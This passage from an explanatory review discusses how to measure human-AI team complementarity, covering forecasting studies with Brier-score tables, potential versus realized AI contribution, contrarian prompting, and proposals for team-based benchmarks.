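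Kong and colleagues thus find that GPT-4o alone outperforms the team, while Riedl and Weidmann find the opposite. The results probably differ mainly because they measured the AI differently. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, and Llama was right in 79% of those cases, compared with 39% in Riedl and Weidmann's standalone test. Whether a team achieves complementarity can therefore depend on how researchers measure the AI's accuracy on its own.

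### Which users benefit

Working well with an AI seems to be partly a separate skill from working well alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people's ability alone correlated with their ability with a chatbot at 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. The weakest users gained the most. Users whose prompts took account of what the AI knew and needed to know did better with it, but not significantly better alone. Riedl and Weidmann caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, because a clear prompt can get a better answer whatever the user was thinking.

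*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. People discussed the questions in groups of three and then made their own forecasts, some with a language model and some without. Ming afterwards sorted those with a model into three styles. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

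| Forecasters | Number | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people with a model averaged about 13.6, weighted by group size, which was only slightly better than the people without one and far worse than the models alone. That average includes one group that did much better than unaided people and another that did much worse. Ming writes that the best group "matched or exceeded" the market, but the group's average score was slightly worse than the market's.

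General reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people without AI, with a correlation of about 0.45, but not among people with AI. Skill at seeing another person's point of view predicted accuracy with AI, though more weakly (0.32). These results are tentative. Two of the styles had only nine people each, and members of the same group had discussed the same questions, so their forecasts were not independent. Ming also classified people by style after watching how they worked, so the study can't show that teaching someone the best style would improve their forecasts.

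### What the AI could add and what it does add

An evaluator can measure an AI's potential contribution, which assumes perfect use of its advice, or its realized contribution to the decisions of real users. In the advice datasets from the previous section, always following the AI would have gained 8 percentage points over always keeping the person's first answer, so the potential contribution was at least that large. People who saw the advice and decided for themselves gained about 4.5 points.

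*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's potential contribution from records of past cases. The evaluator predicts the outcome from the person's decision, with and without the AI's advice, as in the regression that tests whether a forecast adds anything to a market price. The AI's potential contribution is how much its advice improves the decisions based on these predictions. In the paper's experiment, an AI with more potential by this measure also improved real users' decisions more.

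A developer needs both measures because they lead to different fixes. If the potential is low, the AI repeats what users know, and the developer should train it on what they miss. If the potential is high but users achieve little of it, the developer should work on how the AI presents its advice.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that accuracy can be a misleading target. Byun and Wilder combined people's forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments with a language model's forecasts, using a cautious formula that assumes little about the model's quality. After a statistical correction, people's forecasts alone had a squared error of 0.00524.

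| Instruction to the model | Model's own squared error | Correlation with people's errors | Reduction in people's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason as a contrarian | 0.0351 | −0.34 | 6.5% |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.0285 | 0.22 | 2.7% |
| Predict and correct people's errors | 0.0230 | 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.0185 | 0.21 | 1.0% |

Of the instructions Byun and Wilder tested, the contrarian one made the model least accurate but most useful. The benefits are small, and the study gives no margins of error for them. The contrarian instruction was also the only one that made the correlation negative, and it did so on only one of two datasets. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers will need to train models to supply complementary information, since prompting alone is unreliable.

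A buyer mostly needs to know the AI's realized contribution, measured with the buyer's own staff and cases. An AI's potential contribution is of little use to a hospital whose physicians ignore its advice. The buyer should also subtract the money, time and effort spent using the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that under complementarity any improvement counts as a success, no matter how small it is or how much time and effort it takes.

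A regulator checking whether an AI is safe to use as an advisor also needs the realized contribution, both on average and separately for cases the AI gets wrong and for different groups of users and patients. For deliberate misuse, the potential contribution matters more, because a determined user may learn to get the most out of the system. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether an AI could help someone design a biological weapon are already tests of a human-AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

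### Should benchmarks test teams?

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to publish team results alongside standalone ones. As a first benchmark, they suggest real problems from open-source software projects, with four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with the AI in real time, and a person and an AI working at different times. Evaluators would record how many problems each solved, how long it took and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without the AI before and afterwards, to see whether working with it had improved their skills. Because the design tests the person and the AI separately as well as together, evaluators could calculate the leave-one-out contribution of each.

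One objection is that testing AIs with people is expensive. If teams using either of two AIs are about 80% accurate, an evaluator needs roughly 1,600 answers with each AI for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points, and more if each person gives several answers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share testing platforms and save full team tests for systems close to release, using cheap standalone tests and trials with simulated users for earlier versions. They accept that simulated users probably show too little of real people's biases, tiredness and variety, so trials with them should only screen systems, not replace tests with people.

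Variation between users makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. An AI could look better because its testers were more skilled. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers who study human behaviour already handle this by testing the same people under several conditions, using large enough samples and describing the participants. They say a measure of people's skill at working with AI is urgently needed. Riedl and Weidmann's method is a step towards one, although they say it can't reliably rank individual users. A benchmark should also report how results vary between users, because an AI that helps most users a little may be a better choice than one that helps a few users a lot and misleads the rest.

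Team results can also go out of date. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether complementarity lasts when users learn or developers update the AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring whether a team improves over time, which treats learning as part of the result, but a buyer still wouldn't know how long a published score will hold. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, and would also report how stable it is under updates. In practice, that means repeating at least a small test after each major update.

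Finally, a team benchmark can still be useful when the AI does better alone. Every team test should include the AI alone as a condition, since otherwise nobody would discover that the person was making the results worse. An organization that discovered this could train its staff to use the advice better or let the AI decide alone. If it kept the person for accountability, the test would show how much accuracy it lost by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues don't propose abandoning standalone tests, and they agree that a driverless car must be safe without help.
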